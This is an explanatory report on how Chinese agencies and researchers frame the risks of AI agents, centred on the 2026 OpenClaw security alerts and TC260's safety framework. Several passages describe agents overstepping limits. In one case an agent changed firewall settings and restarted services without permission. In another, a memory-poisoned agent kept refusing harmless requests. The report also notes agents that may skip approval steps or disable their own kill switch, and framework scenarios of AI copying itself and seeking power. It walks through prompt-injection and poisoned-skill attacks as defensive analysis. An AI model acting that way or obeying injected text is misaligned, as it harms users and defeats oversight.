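# How Chinese Security and AI Safety Communities Describe the Risks of Autonomous AI Agents

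## Who writes about agent risks in China, and what do their main terms mean?

An AI agent is a computer system that works through the steps towards a goal a person gives it, using other programs as tools. Most agents now run on a large language model, as chatbots do, but an agent can also act on the text the model produces. If a user asks for a Friday train to Shanghai, a chatbot lists some departures. An agent can open the booking site, check the times against the user's calendar, fill in the passenger's details, pay with a stored card and save the ticket. An agent's mistake can therefore spend the user's money rather than just waste a little time, and attackers have a reason to steal the passwords it holds.

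In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of agents and new smart devices by 2027. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online services and AI, joined two other bodies in issuing a national policy on agents. The CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), which explains the policy, lists privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and "behavioral loss-of-control" among the risks that agents have already brought.

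That policy also gives the official definition of agents, which the English version from China's State Council renders as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". Engineers define them similarly. *General Framework of AI Agents*, a paper that draws on systems from the technology company ByteDance, describes an agent as task-oriented, reasoning with a language model and using tools and memory. Textbooks define agents more broadly. *智能体基础* ("Foundations of agents"), a chapter from Tsinghua University Press, starts from the classic definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, and its examples include smart speakers and self-driving cars. Writing on agent risk mostly assumes the narrower sense of a system that completes tasks.

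### Who can bind, test, warn or advise

The CAC is one of the few bodies writing about agent risk that can compel companies to act. Companies need its review before they offer generative AI to the public, and Elmgren and Guest (2024), in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, judged that if anyone in China blocked a model on safety grounds, it would probably be the CAC. They also call it the country's primary online censorship office, which affects how it understands risk. The CAC answers to the Communist Party leadership, though sources differ on who directly oversees it. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) places it directly under the Party's Central Propaganda Department. The English translation of MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) treats "CAC" as another name for the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Party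 body. Formally, they are one office with two names.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which reports to the State Council, can also issue binding rules, often jointly with the CAC. It also issues warnings through the national platform it runs for sharing software vulnerabilities. TC260, the cybersecurity committee of the national standards body, drafts most AI security standards under CAC guidance but cannot impose fines.

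Several institutes test AI systems. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, has evaluated AI products since 2018 and has considerable influence on companies through an industry alliance it manages. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes an open invitation for companies to register. Elmgren and Guest suspect that companies take part largely because a good score helps sell their products. The government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory builds models and publishes tests, including SALAD-Bench, which checks whether a model will help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Its director, Zhou Bowen, has spoken publicly about losing control of AI.

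In Beijing, Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), which is roughly a municipal version of a national AI safety institute. It appears to test Chinese models, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). The city and the Ministry of Science and Technology fund the older Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Its test platform, FlagEval, has a safety category that includes content "harmful to the national image" and help with cyberattacks.

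Two state bodies matter here mainly because they warn the public. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, issues security alerts. A 2018 reorganisation moved its parent centre from MIIT to the CAC's office. The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, has strong investigative powers, but on agents it has mostly published consumer advice. AI Safety in China reported that both issued warnings in March 2026 about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer.

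That newsletter comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise with no regulatory power. Concordia convenes forums, publishes an annual survey of the field and runs a platform that monitors risks from frontier models. Much of what English-speaking readers know about Chinese AI safety comes from material it selects and translates. Its work is careful, but it also takes part in the debate it reports on.

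The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a coalition whose members include CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy. Its listed address and telephone number are both at Tsinghua University. It launched in February 2025 on the fringe of the Paris AI summit. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* records that the summit's official list of side events billed it as "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute". The British and American institutes of that name test models, but Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA represents China abroad and advises the government, and shows few signs of testing anything itself. The well-connected experts around it include Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who has warned of human extinction, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. Its leaders say that the government backs them, which Singer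 and colleagues find credible, though they could not establish the exact relationship. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, uses "research network" instead of "association" and puts development before safety.

### How much force a document has

A warning about agents has very different consequences in a statute than in a company pledge, though press reports often call both "rules". The types of document below run from strongest to weakest.

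| Type of document | Who issues it | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binds everyone | Cybersecurity Law; Personal Information Protection Law |
| Departmental measures | Ministries and regulators, by formal order | Bind companies, with penalties | 2026 measures on humanlike AI services |
| Policy opinions | Ministries and regulators | Direct officials and signal later rules; no penalties of their own | May 2026 policy on agents |
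| National standard | National standards body, often from a TC260 draft | Voluntary unless mandatory by designation or a rule relies on it | Security requirements for generative AI, in force from November 2025 |
| Practice guide or technical guidance | TC260 | Advice on method | February 2024 guidance on testing generative AI |
| Voluntary framework | TC260 | Advice on types of risk and how to manage them | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 |
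| Industry pact | Companies | A public promise | December 2024 AI safety commitments |

The upper part of this order is settled law. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), a law firm's survey of Chinese AI regulation, sets out the same structure, with basic statutes first, then departmental rules and normative documents for particular uses of AI. *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (Jia and Long, 2026) notes that China had no statute devoted to AI in January 2026. Regulators therefore have to build on general laws about networks, data and personal information. None of the last three types is binding, so their order reflects practical weight.

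DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025), a guide from a Stanford project, calls standards "soft law", generally nonbinding but useful to companies that want to know where regulation is going. For public-facing models, however, standards can be binding in practice. Developers must file these models with the CAC before launch, and the China Media Project reports that the CAC applies its standards at that point, so a "voluntary" standard may determine whether a product goes on sale.

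Risks named in guidance can also be dropped when it is turned into a standard. TC260's technical guidance of February 2024 encouraged companies to consider long-term risks such as deception and self-improvement, though it gave no tests for them. Elmgren and Guest noted that when the committee began turning the guidance into a national standard, which carries more authority, the draft omitted that passage. A risk's appearance in a low-ranking document is therefore weak evidence that companies will ever have to act on it.

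### Anquan, shikong and kekong

*Anquan* (安全) means both "safety", the absence of accidental harm, and "security", protection from attack. Chinese readers usually tell the two apart by context, or do not need to, but English translators have to choose. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, published a bilingual version of the May 2026 agent policy that translates *anquan* as "safety" in the basic principles and "security" in the passage on software tools. Both choices are reasonable, but someone reading only the English would not guess that the Chinese word is the same.

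Translating 安全 as "safety" or "security" can change what a policy requires. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for 建立人工智能安全监管制度, which the Carnegie Endowment (2024) translated as "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Under that translation, an inspector would check whether an agent might delete a user's files during a legitimate task and whether someone could stop it. If the word were translated as "security", the inspector would check whether a hostile party could hijack the agent, whether data leaks abroad, and whether the agent's output might threaten political order. A company could pass one inspection and fail the other, since an agent that no outsider can hijack may still pay the wrong bill. The official explanation of the 2024 sentence did not settle which meaning was intended. According to Singer and colleagues, it referred to employment,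 privacy and "the norms of international relations", while a later newspaper article by a senior official in Jiangsu Province called for research on "frontier safety technology".

Analysts disagree about which meaning of *anquan* dominates. When leading Chinese developers signed their safety commitments in December 2024, the official English text translated the word as "safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw a strong similarity between the commitments and international thinking on catastrophic risk. The China Media Project responded by pointing to the standard that took effect in November 2025, which ten of the seventeen signatories had helped to write. It requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and lists 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". The standard is good evidence that political security ranks high when the CAC approves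 a chatbot, but it is weaker evidence about agents, because the test questions concern what a model writes rather than what it does, which is the distinctive danger of an agent.

*Shikong* (失控) means loss of control, and Chinese speakers use it for anything from a skidding car to a machine uprising. In writing on AI, the strong sense is a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system, and the weak sense is a malfunction. The weak sense better fits the CAC official's use of 行为失控 ("behavioural loss of control"), which was listed with privacy leaks and unauthorised operations as a risk of products already on sale. A report from a major state-affiliated think tank used the strong sense. According to AI Safety in China's summary, the report acknowledged loss of control over human-level general AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. The two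 texts need not contradict each other, even though only the first treats *shikong* as a present risk.

*Kekong* (可控), "controllable", also has two meanings. Applied to a machine, it means that people can supervise, limit and stop it. The agent policy is closer to this sense where it calls for tools to detect, block and recover from an agent's non-compliant behaviour. In industrial policy, usually in the phrase 自主可控 ("independent and controllable"), the word means free from dependence on foreign suppliers. Elmgren and Guest cite the analyst Matt Sheehan, who found that when the Party has called for AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", it has historically meant national security and sovereign control more than technical safety. An agent can meet either standard without the other. For example, one built on an American model may be easy to stop but still depend on a foreign supplier.

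### Zhinengti and the Doubao and Qwen closures

Chinese writers had several words for "agent", which DigiChina sorted into two groups in October 2025. One group uses 代理 (*daili*), a proxy or representative who acts for somebody else, and the other uses 智能体 (*zhinengti*), literally an "intelligent entity", which stresses independence. The term 智能代理 (*zhineng daili*), "intelligent agent", falls between the two, and CAICT used it in the title of a 2025 standard. An earlier CAICT report had used both 智能代理 and 智能体, sometimes adding "AGENT" in English for clarity. DigiChina concluded that the definition was still taking shape.

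Official usage has since moved towards *zhinengti*. The Internet Society of China's *Requirements of artificial intelligent agent application scenarios based on large scale model* (2025) translates the word as "ai agent", and the May 2026 policy uses it throughout. *Daili* is also the legal term for agency, so it suggests a principal on whose behalf the agent acts and who may have to answer for it, an association that *zhinengti* lacks.

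It also has a second everyday meaning, which caused some confusion in July 2026. Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot app, and Qwen, its rival from Alibaba, had for some time let users create a *zhinengti* by giving the chatbot a name, a character and a way of speaking. The result might be a tutor or a role-playing partner. On the night of 3 July Doubao told users that the feature would close on 15 July. Qwen followed the next morning, with user-made and humanlike agents going on 10 July and its wider "agent functions and services" five days later, according to Chen (2026), in *Are we human?*

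The two companies were reacting to a rule about emotional attachment. On 10 April the CAC and four other bodies had issued interim measures on humanlike interaction services. Latham & Watkins list the other four as the national planning commission, MIIT, the police ministry and the market regulator. The measures are departmental and appear as Order No. 21 in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the full text. They apply to services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and manner of speech to provide sustained emotional interaction. Customer service, question-answering, workplace and research tools are excluded unless they provide such interaction.

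Providers may not induce emotional dependence or offer minors a virtual partner or relative. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* lists the other requirements: a break reminder after two hours of continuous use, parental consent for users under 14, and a safety assessment once a service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Penalties range from warnings to suspension and fines. It is unclear exactly which services the rules cover. The December 2025 draft said only "emotional interaction", which Jia and Long thought might need further definition, and the final version added "sustained". The legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, still want a general definition backed by a list of examples. Faced with this uncertainty and no detailed compliance standards yet, the big platforms removed the personas and kept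 their general assistants running.

Very little of this concerns agents that carry out tasks, but some English-language coverage used the word "agent" anyway. TechNode published *ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen to shut down AI agent features* (2026), and the South China Morning Post, which ran Chen's report, asked why the companies were "disabling AI agents in China". "Agent" translates *zhinengti*, the term used in the apps and by Luo (2026) in *豆包千问智能体功能7月15日下线 AI拟人化互动新规同日施行*. Caixin's *Alibaba, ByteDance Pull Persona Chatbots as China Tightens AI Rules* (2026) used a better English term, "persona chatbots". China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026) said that these features were distinct from agents that shop, book or automate office work, and that they predated the rise of such products in 2025. Lv (2026) made the same distinction in *ByteDance,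 Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*.

The government's definition separates agents from companion personas. A companion persona interacts with its user and may remember past conversations, but it does not execute tasks. The two can overlap in practice. Chen notes that users could customise some of the closed agents for particular tasks and skills, and Just Security points out that a writing assistant can turn into a confidant. Their risks still differ. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, TC260's plan for agent standards concentrates on data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. The July measures mainly address dependence and harm to mental health.

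State media also mix chatbot characters with autonomous agents. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), a Global Times article, covers the closures, the May policy on autonomous agents, and a statement by Shanghai's internet office that platforms there had removed more than 14,000 non-compliant "AI agents". The article describes offences on some platforms that include impersonating official bodies and vulgar role-play, so many of the 14,000 may have been chatbot characters, and the figure cannot be used as a count of autonomous systems that misbehaved.

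## What did Chinese cyber agencies warn of when OpenClaw spread?

OpenClaw carries out tasks for a user, who installs it on a computer and sends it requests through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Slack. It can compile research from websites, draft emails or test code, according to IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), a guide to safe use from Singapore's media and technology regulator. It typically sends the user's message, sometimes with files or emails, to an outside language model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, then performs the step the model chooses. By default, it can open any file that the user's account can open. It keeps a memory between sessions and gains new abilities from "skills", which are files of instructions and code that anyone can write and share.

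The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 as a hobby project, which he first called Clawdbot and then Moltbot. Chinese users call it "the lobster" after its red logo. By March 2026, Tencent, Moonshot AI and MiniMax offered one-click installation (Liao and Chen, *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*, 2026). Fortune (2026) listed Alibaba Cloud, ByteDance, JD.com and Baidu among the other companies that had adopted OpenClaw or a spin-off. Some companies held public events to help people set it up, and footage of the crowds outside Tencent's and Baidu's headquarters spread widely on social media (Global Voices, *China catches 'lobster fever' as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw*, 2026). Baptista reported for Reuters that a Tencent session in Shenzhen drew children and retirees as well as developers. OpenClaw needs a careful set-up, but it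 was reaching people with little experience of securing a computer.

### The alerts of February and March 2026

MIIT's vulnerability platform issued the first official warning on 5 February. It warned that some OpenClaw installations carried "high security risks" under default or poor settings (Reuters, *China warns of security risks linked to OpenClaw open-source AI agent*, 2026). In January, a security researcher had already found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet, according to MITRE (2026), an American research organisation. The researcher could read the passwords and keys stored there, and obtained root access, the highest level of permission, by typing requests into the chat window.

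CNCERT issued its alert on 10 March. The full text, in Huanqiu's *国家互联网应急中心发布关于OpenClaw安全应用的风险提示* (2026), calls OpenClaw's default security configuration 极为脆弱, which China Daily (2026) translated as "extremely fragile". CNCERT reasoned that an agent needs broad permissions to act alone, so an attacker who finds one way in can easily take over the whole system. WeChat users forwarded a People's Daily report on the alert more than 100,000 times, according to AI Safety in China.

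Other agencies quickly followed. On 11 March the MIIT platform published "six dos and six don'ts", which Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) summarised in English. The national research centre for industrial information security wrote to factories on 12 March, and a cybersecurity centre under the Ministry of Public Security issued its own alert the next day. The Ministry of State Security then published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which added the spread of misinformation to the list of dangers. Cui's *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (2026) reports that on 22 March CNCERT and an industry association published separate advice for individuals, enterprises, cloud providers and developers. TC260 also drafted a deployment guide, which it completed in July.

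The Ministry of Public Security's centre also counted more than 200,000 active OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet on 13 March, about 23,000 of them in China, according to *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw* (Zhao, 2026). Other counts vary widely. Knownsec's *openclaw-security* (2026) reports that the security firm identified 63,026 installations worldwide on 4 March, while an undated notice from Shanghai Jian Qiao University, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, put the number above 340,000. Growth may explain some of the gap, but scanners also differ in what they can recognise. All these figures measure exposure and don't show how many installations attackers broke into.

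### CNCERT's four risks

CNCERT listed prompt injection first. A language model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one run of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from the rest. An attacker can therefore hide an instruction in a page, such as one to send out the computer's security keys. When the user asks for a summary of that page, the model treats the hidden instruction as part of the job, and the agent sends the keys using permissions the user has given it, so the attacker doesn't need to break into the computer.

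In *Taming OpenClaw*, a paper from Tsinghua University and the payments company Ant Group, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted an instruction in a web page. OpenClaw dropped the user's request and printed the text they had chosen. The security company PromptArmor showed how an injected instruction could also leak data, according to The Hacker News. The instruction makes the agent write a link to the attacker's site with private data in the address. The messaging app automatically fetches a preview of the link, which sends the data to the attacker before anyone clicks.

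The second risk, which CNCERT calls 误操作 ("misoperation"), needs no attacker. OpenClaw may misunderstand what its user wants and permanently delete emails or core production data. Deng and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked for a basic security check. The agent then changed the firewall settings and restarted services without permission, until nobody could reach the system. Each step was defensible given the one before. The researchers call this "intent drift" and trace it to an ambiguous instruction. According to the university notice from Shanghai, such errors are more common when the user connects a small or outdated model.

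The third risk is poisoned plugins, known as skills. Because a skill can contain commands as well as text, installing one is like running a stranger's program. CNCERT warned that some skills steal keys or install a back door that lets an attacker use the computer later. Koi Security, a firm whose scans IMDA cites, found 341 malicious skills on the ClawHub marketplace on 1 February and 824 by 16 February. Some posed as YouTube downloaders or cryptocurrency wallet trackers. Deng and colleagues showed that a poisoned skill can also quietly take the place of a legitimate one, so that an ordinary request produces whatever the attacker wants.

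The last risk on CNCERT's list is known software vulnerabilities, the programming errors that any complex program has. Once someone publishes an error, attackers can scan for machines that still run the old version. IMDA reported more than 400 published vulnerabilities by late April, over 100 of them high-severity and more than ten critical. The default settings made them easier to exploit. Older versions accepted connections from any network address, and the Ministry of Public Security's centre warned that remote users did not have to prove who they were.

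CNCERT listed its advice separately from the risks. The table pairs each risk with the most directly relevant measures and adds advice from the "six dos and six don'ts" that the MIIT platform issued a day later.

| Risk | CNCERT, 10 March | MIIT platform, 11 March |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Isolate the agent in a container, a closed-off part of the computer; do not store keys as readable text | Filter web pages; avoid unknown sites and untrusted documents |
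| Misread instructions | Limit the agent's permissions; keep full logs | Require confirmation before it deletes files, sends data or changes settings |
| Malicious plugins | Install only signed plugins from trusted sources; turn off automatic updates | Read the code first; refuse skills that ask for a password or run a shell script |
| Known vulnerabilities | Keep the control port off the public internet; require a login; install patches | Use the latest official version; check after each update that the patch worked |

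CNCERT's advice protects least against an agent misreading its instructions. A container limits which files the agent can reach, and a log records what it deleted, but neither stops it from deleting a file it needed for the task. The MIIT platform addresses this by calling for human approval. It also told users to follow "least privilege", which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires.

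CNCERT's advice to turn off automatic updates appears in its passage on plugins, so it need not conflict with the advice to install patches promptly. Automatic plugin updates are risky because, as Deng and colleagues explain, a developer can make a harmless skill malicious through a later update.

### Bans, approvals and subsidies

None of these alerts told the public to stop using OpenClaw. Reports of bans come from a Bloomberg story of 11 March based on anonymous sources, which The Star in Malaysia ran as *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). According to the story, government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Some had to report existing installations for checks and possible removal. Certain employees of state banks and some agencies faced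 an outright ban, which included personal phones using the company network. One source said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Other notices only required prior approval.

Reuters could not immediately verify the story, according to *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (Parashuraman, 2026). Bank employees independently told Liao and Chen that internal bank networks strictly limit access to such tools. At some brokerages, trading and engineering teams were trying OpenClaw for reports and research. The Tom's Hardware headline, *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, goes further than the evidence, since even that article's opening describes a warning. Bloomberg's sources described a mix of bans, approval rules and warnings that varied by employer.

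The published alerts are advice, although they contain the word 禁止 ("prohibit"). The industrial centre, for example, told factories never to connect OpenClaw directly to the networks that control machinery, but it listed this under recommendations and set no penalty (Huanqiu, *国家工业信息安全发展研究中心发布关于工业领域OpenClaw应用的风险预警通报*, 2026). Such advice can become firmer inside an institution. *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*, a notice from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, gives a checklist that includes testing whether port 18789 is open and keeping classified research data out of the software.

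Local governments were offering subsidies while the central agencies were issuing warnings. Shenzhen's Longgang district published draft support measures on 7 March and Wuxi's high-tech zone followed on 9 March, the day before CNCERT's alert, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese cities race to build AI agent hubs around OpenClaw* (2026). Longgang proposed up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) in seed funding, emphasizing companies run by one person. Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan, which Fortune linked to breakthroughs in robotics and industry. Hefei's high-tech zone promised up to 10 million yuan in vouchers for computing power. Cheng (2026), in *China's OpenClaw push*, counted six districts with draft packages within a week. These sums were proposed maximums. Longgang was taking comments until 6 April, according to teiss' *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's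 security concerns*.

Local governments continued to promote OpenClaw after the warnings. On 14 March, four days after CNCERT's alert, Longgang held an "OpenClaw conference" at which Moonshot engineers installed the software for free, according to KrASIA's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments*. Shenzhen Government Online described a "Government Lobster" that works as a digital employee on a government network, behind existing cloud security. The districts' goal of more installations was partly compatible with the central agencies' goal of safer ones. But the safety of a free installation at a public event depends on its settings, and CNCERT had just described the default settings as extremely fragile.

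### Technical responses

Researchers and security companies started looking for defences and more flaws. Deng and colleagues produced the most systematic academic work, which divides an agent's operation into five stages and proposes a layer of defence for each.

| Stage | Example of a threat | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|
| Starting up | A malicious skill | Analyse the skill's code and check its signature |
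| Taking in information | Prompt injection | Mark outside text as untrusted and screen it for commands |
| Reasoning and remembering | A false rule planted in memory | Check new memories and restore a clean copy if needed |
| Deciding | Drift away from the user's request | Have a second model compare the plan with the request |
| Acting | Theft of data or takeover of the machine | Block forbidden actions in the operating system; ask a person about irreversible ones |

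They argue that a single defence fails because attacks move between stages. In one of their trials, an attacker planted a false rule in OpenClaw's memory, and the agent kept refusing harmless requests in later sessions. Isolating the agent would not have removed the rule.

The paper argues convincingly for several layers, but its design offers less overlap than it suggests. It lists fifteen types of threat and marks which layers would counter each one. Ten, including prompt injection and memory poisoning, have only one layer against them. If the filter misses a hidden instruction, the later layers can only limit the damage. The paper reports successful attacks but no test of the five layers working together.

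On 18 March, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and a partner laboratory released a free tool called Foresight ClawAudit. It scans an OpenClaw installation at more than 30 checkpoints in eight categories, according to Xinhua's *Beijing researchers release safety detection tool for OpenClaw* (2026). The tool suits the problem the agencies stressed most, insecure settings, because a program can check settings much more easily than it can predict whether an agent will misread a request.

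CAICT, working with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University, found a flaw in OpenClaw itself. OpenClaw passed text from the language model to the computer's command line without properly neutralising characters that have a special meaning there, so an attacker who could influence the model's output could add commands and run programs on the machine. The team reported the flaw and a suggested fix to MIIT's platform and to the developer community on GitHub, according to ChainCatcher's *The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology collaborates with universities* (2026). This attack combines two of the risks CNCERT warned of, because a manipulated prompt triggers an ordinary programming error.

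The security company Qihoo 360 found a similar combination: an attacker with basic membership in a group chat could exploit how OpenClaw handles media files to bypass its tool permissions and steal files from the computer. More than 170,000 reachable installations were at risk, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese cybersecurity firm 360 uncovers high-severity vulnerability in OpenClaw* (2026), and a national vulnerability database confirmed the flaw. 360 later used its own agent to search OpenClaw products for weaknesses and found more than 20, according to 360 Vulnerability Research Institute's *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis*.

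Knownsec also published guidance, which covers the full life of an installation. NSFOCUS's *Building an OpenClaw Defense System with Multiple-Layer Protection* (2026) stresses "shadow AI", agents that employees install without telling their employer and that a company's outer defences may miss. These firms have a commercial interest in the subject, and the official advice helps them. The MIIT platform consulted security companies on its guidelines, which suggest security tools and antivirus software for real-time protection. The firms' specific findings are more persuasive than their general warnings, especially when a public database has confirmed those findings.

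### Where the alerts place the danger

Three of CNCERT's four risks require an attacker. CNCERT attributes attackers' success to weak default settings and 不当安装和使用 ("improper installation and use"), so most of the alert's advice is for the person who installs the software. That is understandable in an emergency notice about a foreign open-source program. Chinese agencies have little influence over its developer, whom OpenAI had by then hired, but they can reach Chinese users and cloud companies. The 22 March guidelines shifted some of the work to cloud providers, who were to assess security and strengthen the basic protection of their machines.

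The agencies also warned about the agent's own behaviour. The Ministry of Public Security's centre warned that OpenClaw might take unauthorised actions or ignore its user's instructions. The industrial centre wrote that the agent could disregard an operator's legitimate orders and issue wrong commands of its own, which might stop a production line or cause an accident. It attributed this risk to an inherent defect in how OpenClaw manages permissions, made worse by its unreliable understanding of instructions, and did not suggest that the model has goals of its own.

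These texts use *shikong* ("loss of control") in an equally narrow sense. The MIIT platform used it for an agent that, in extreme cases, keeps placing financial trades because it has no circuit breaker (an automatic cut-off). The industrial centre used it for factory control systems after an attacker has taken over the agent. A cut-off would help in the first case, and a separate network would help in the second. Neither text discusses an agent that hides what it is doing or works around the cut-off.

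The alerts also leave out *kekong* in the sense of independence from foreign suppliers. The MIIT platform told users to download the official version and avoid third-party copies, and neither it nor CNCERT recommended a Chinese replacement. More surprisingly, CNCERT warned at length about attackers stealing private files but did not mention that OpenClaw may send the same files to a foreign company's model in normal use. These are short notices about one program, so the omissions are weak evidence of what the agencies believe about agents in general. But someone who knew Chinese views only from these alerts would think agent safety was mainly a matter of secure installation.

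### Singapore's advisory

Singapore's cybersecurity agency, CSA, gave much the same account two months later. Its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), published on 28 May, draws on IMDA's case study and lists five risks: unpatched vulnerabilities, weak access controls, exposure of sensitive data, malicious skills and memory poisoning. The list omits misread instructions, so CNCERT's four headings give more prominence to the agent's own mistakes. IMDA also mentions "unintended actions from creative problem-solving" and unpredictable behaviour when several agents interact. Most of the advice had already appeared in China, including least privilege, trusted skills, timely updates and human approval for irreversible actions.

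The agreement is not fully independent, because IMDA lists China's March guidelines among its references and Tencent among the companies whose experience it used. But MITRE had described the exposed control panels in February, and ThaiCERT, a Thai government team, published *OpenClaw* (2026), on the software's hidden cyber risks, two weeks before CNCERT's alert. The emphasis on attackers and configuration seems to come from the profession more than from China, since cybersecurity agencies' job is to look for weak settings and hostile intruders.

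Singapore's advice goes further on how to contain an agent. IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" a written instruction to ask for approval, so it recommends enforcing approval through the surrounding system where possible. It also wants the kill switch, network limits and logs kept where the agent cannot change them, since an agent that can disable its own kill switch "is not contained". The MIIT platform asked for circuit breakers in financial trading and for detailed logs, but did not say that either should be protected from changes by the agent.

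## How does China's national safety framework classify agent risks?

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, covers a wider range of AI risks than the OpenClaw alerts, which were issued quickly about one program. Each September since 2024, it has published a list of AI risks and recommended responses. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is the first edition to give agents their own category. The committee released it on 14 September at the opening of national cybersecurity week. It developed the framework under CAC guidance with the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a CAC technical centre, research institutes and companies, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

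The framework is voluntary and companies face no penalty for ignoring it, but they still have a reason to read it. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster CCTV that regulators can use it as a 尺子 ("ruler") to measure companies against (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, which covers the 2025 edition, argues that the CAC keeps its influence over AI safety partly through these annual updates.

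### Loss of control in the three versions

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) divided risks into two main classes, flaws inherent in the technology and harms from its application. It listed loss of control among the ethical risks of application, as a possible future risk. In this scenario, AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become "self-aware", seek power and try to take control from humans. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* highlighted that a Chinese standards body had included frontier risks at all. But the scenario was of little use to engineers because it mixed behaviour that a laboratory can test for, such as self-copying, with self-awareness, which has no agreed test.

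TC260 released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, adding the class of derivative risks, which covers wider effects on society, such as on employment and ethics. It also added a principle called 可信应用、防范失控 ("trustworthy application, preventing loss of control"), under which AI should stay under human control. Loss of control, previously one item on a list, thus became a concern for the whole framework. State media put more weight on a change of method. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) described a move from a static list of risks to governance over a system's full life cycle.

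Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer analysed version 2.0 for the Carnegie Endowment and saw growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. They treated the framework as a guide to how "technical experts and policy advisers in China" understand AI risk, though the leadership may not share those experts' concerns. Their reading is somewhat more persuasive because Sheehan had doubted that "controllable" in Party documents meant technical safety. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, lists research organisations and leading enterprises among those who helped draft version 2.0, so some of the concern may have come from people who build the models.

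In version 3.0, TC260 opens the same principle with a call for stronger prevention of 智能体行为失控 ("loss of control over agent behaviour") and other "prominent risks". It wants laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI 始终处于人类控制之下 ("always under human control").

| Version | Main classes | Loss of control | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Inherent, application | A possible future in which AI becomes self-aware and seeks power | No separate category |
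| 2.0, September 2025 | Inherent, application, derivative | A principle for the whole framework | No separate category |
| 3.0, September 2026 | Inherent, application, derivative | The principle now starts with agent behaviour; reported incidents appear in a text box | Four risks under application, plus an appendix |

Wen attributes the new category to a change in how harm spreads. He told CCTV that people used to carry their real-world conduct onto the internet, whereas an agent's online actions now affect the physical world. The committee gave robots and other embodied AI a separate category for the same reason.

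The new attention to control has not replaced economic goals. In the introduction to its principles, TC260 calls the promotion of AI innovation the 第一要务 ("first priority"). In the same paragraph, it calls for active study of common rules for catastrophic AI risks. Its first principle calls for timely measures against dangers to citizens' rights, the public interest, national security and, last in the list, "human survival and development".

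### The three classes in version 3.0

TC260 sorts risks by where they come from. Inherent risks are weaknesses in models, algorithms, data, computing hardware and the software around them. Application risks arise when people misuse AI, overuse it or use it for harmful purposes. Derivative risks are effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics. TC260 also includes AI escaping human control in this category.

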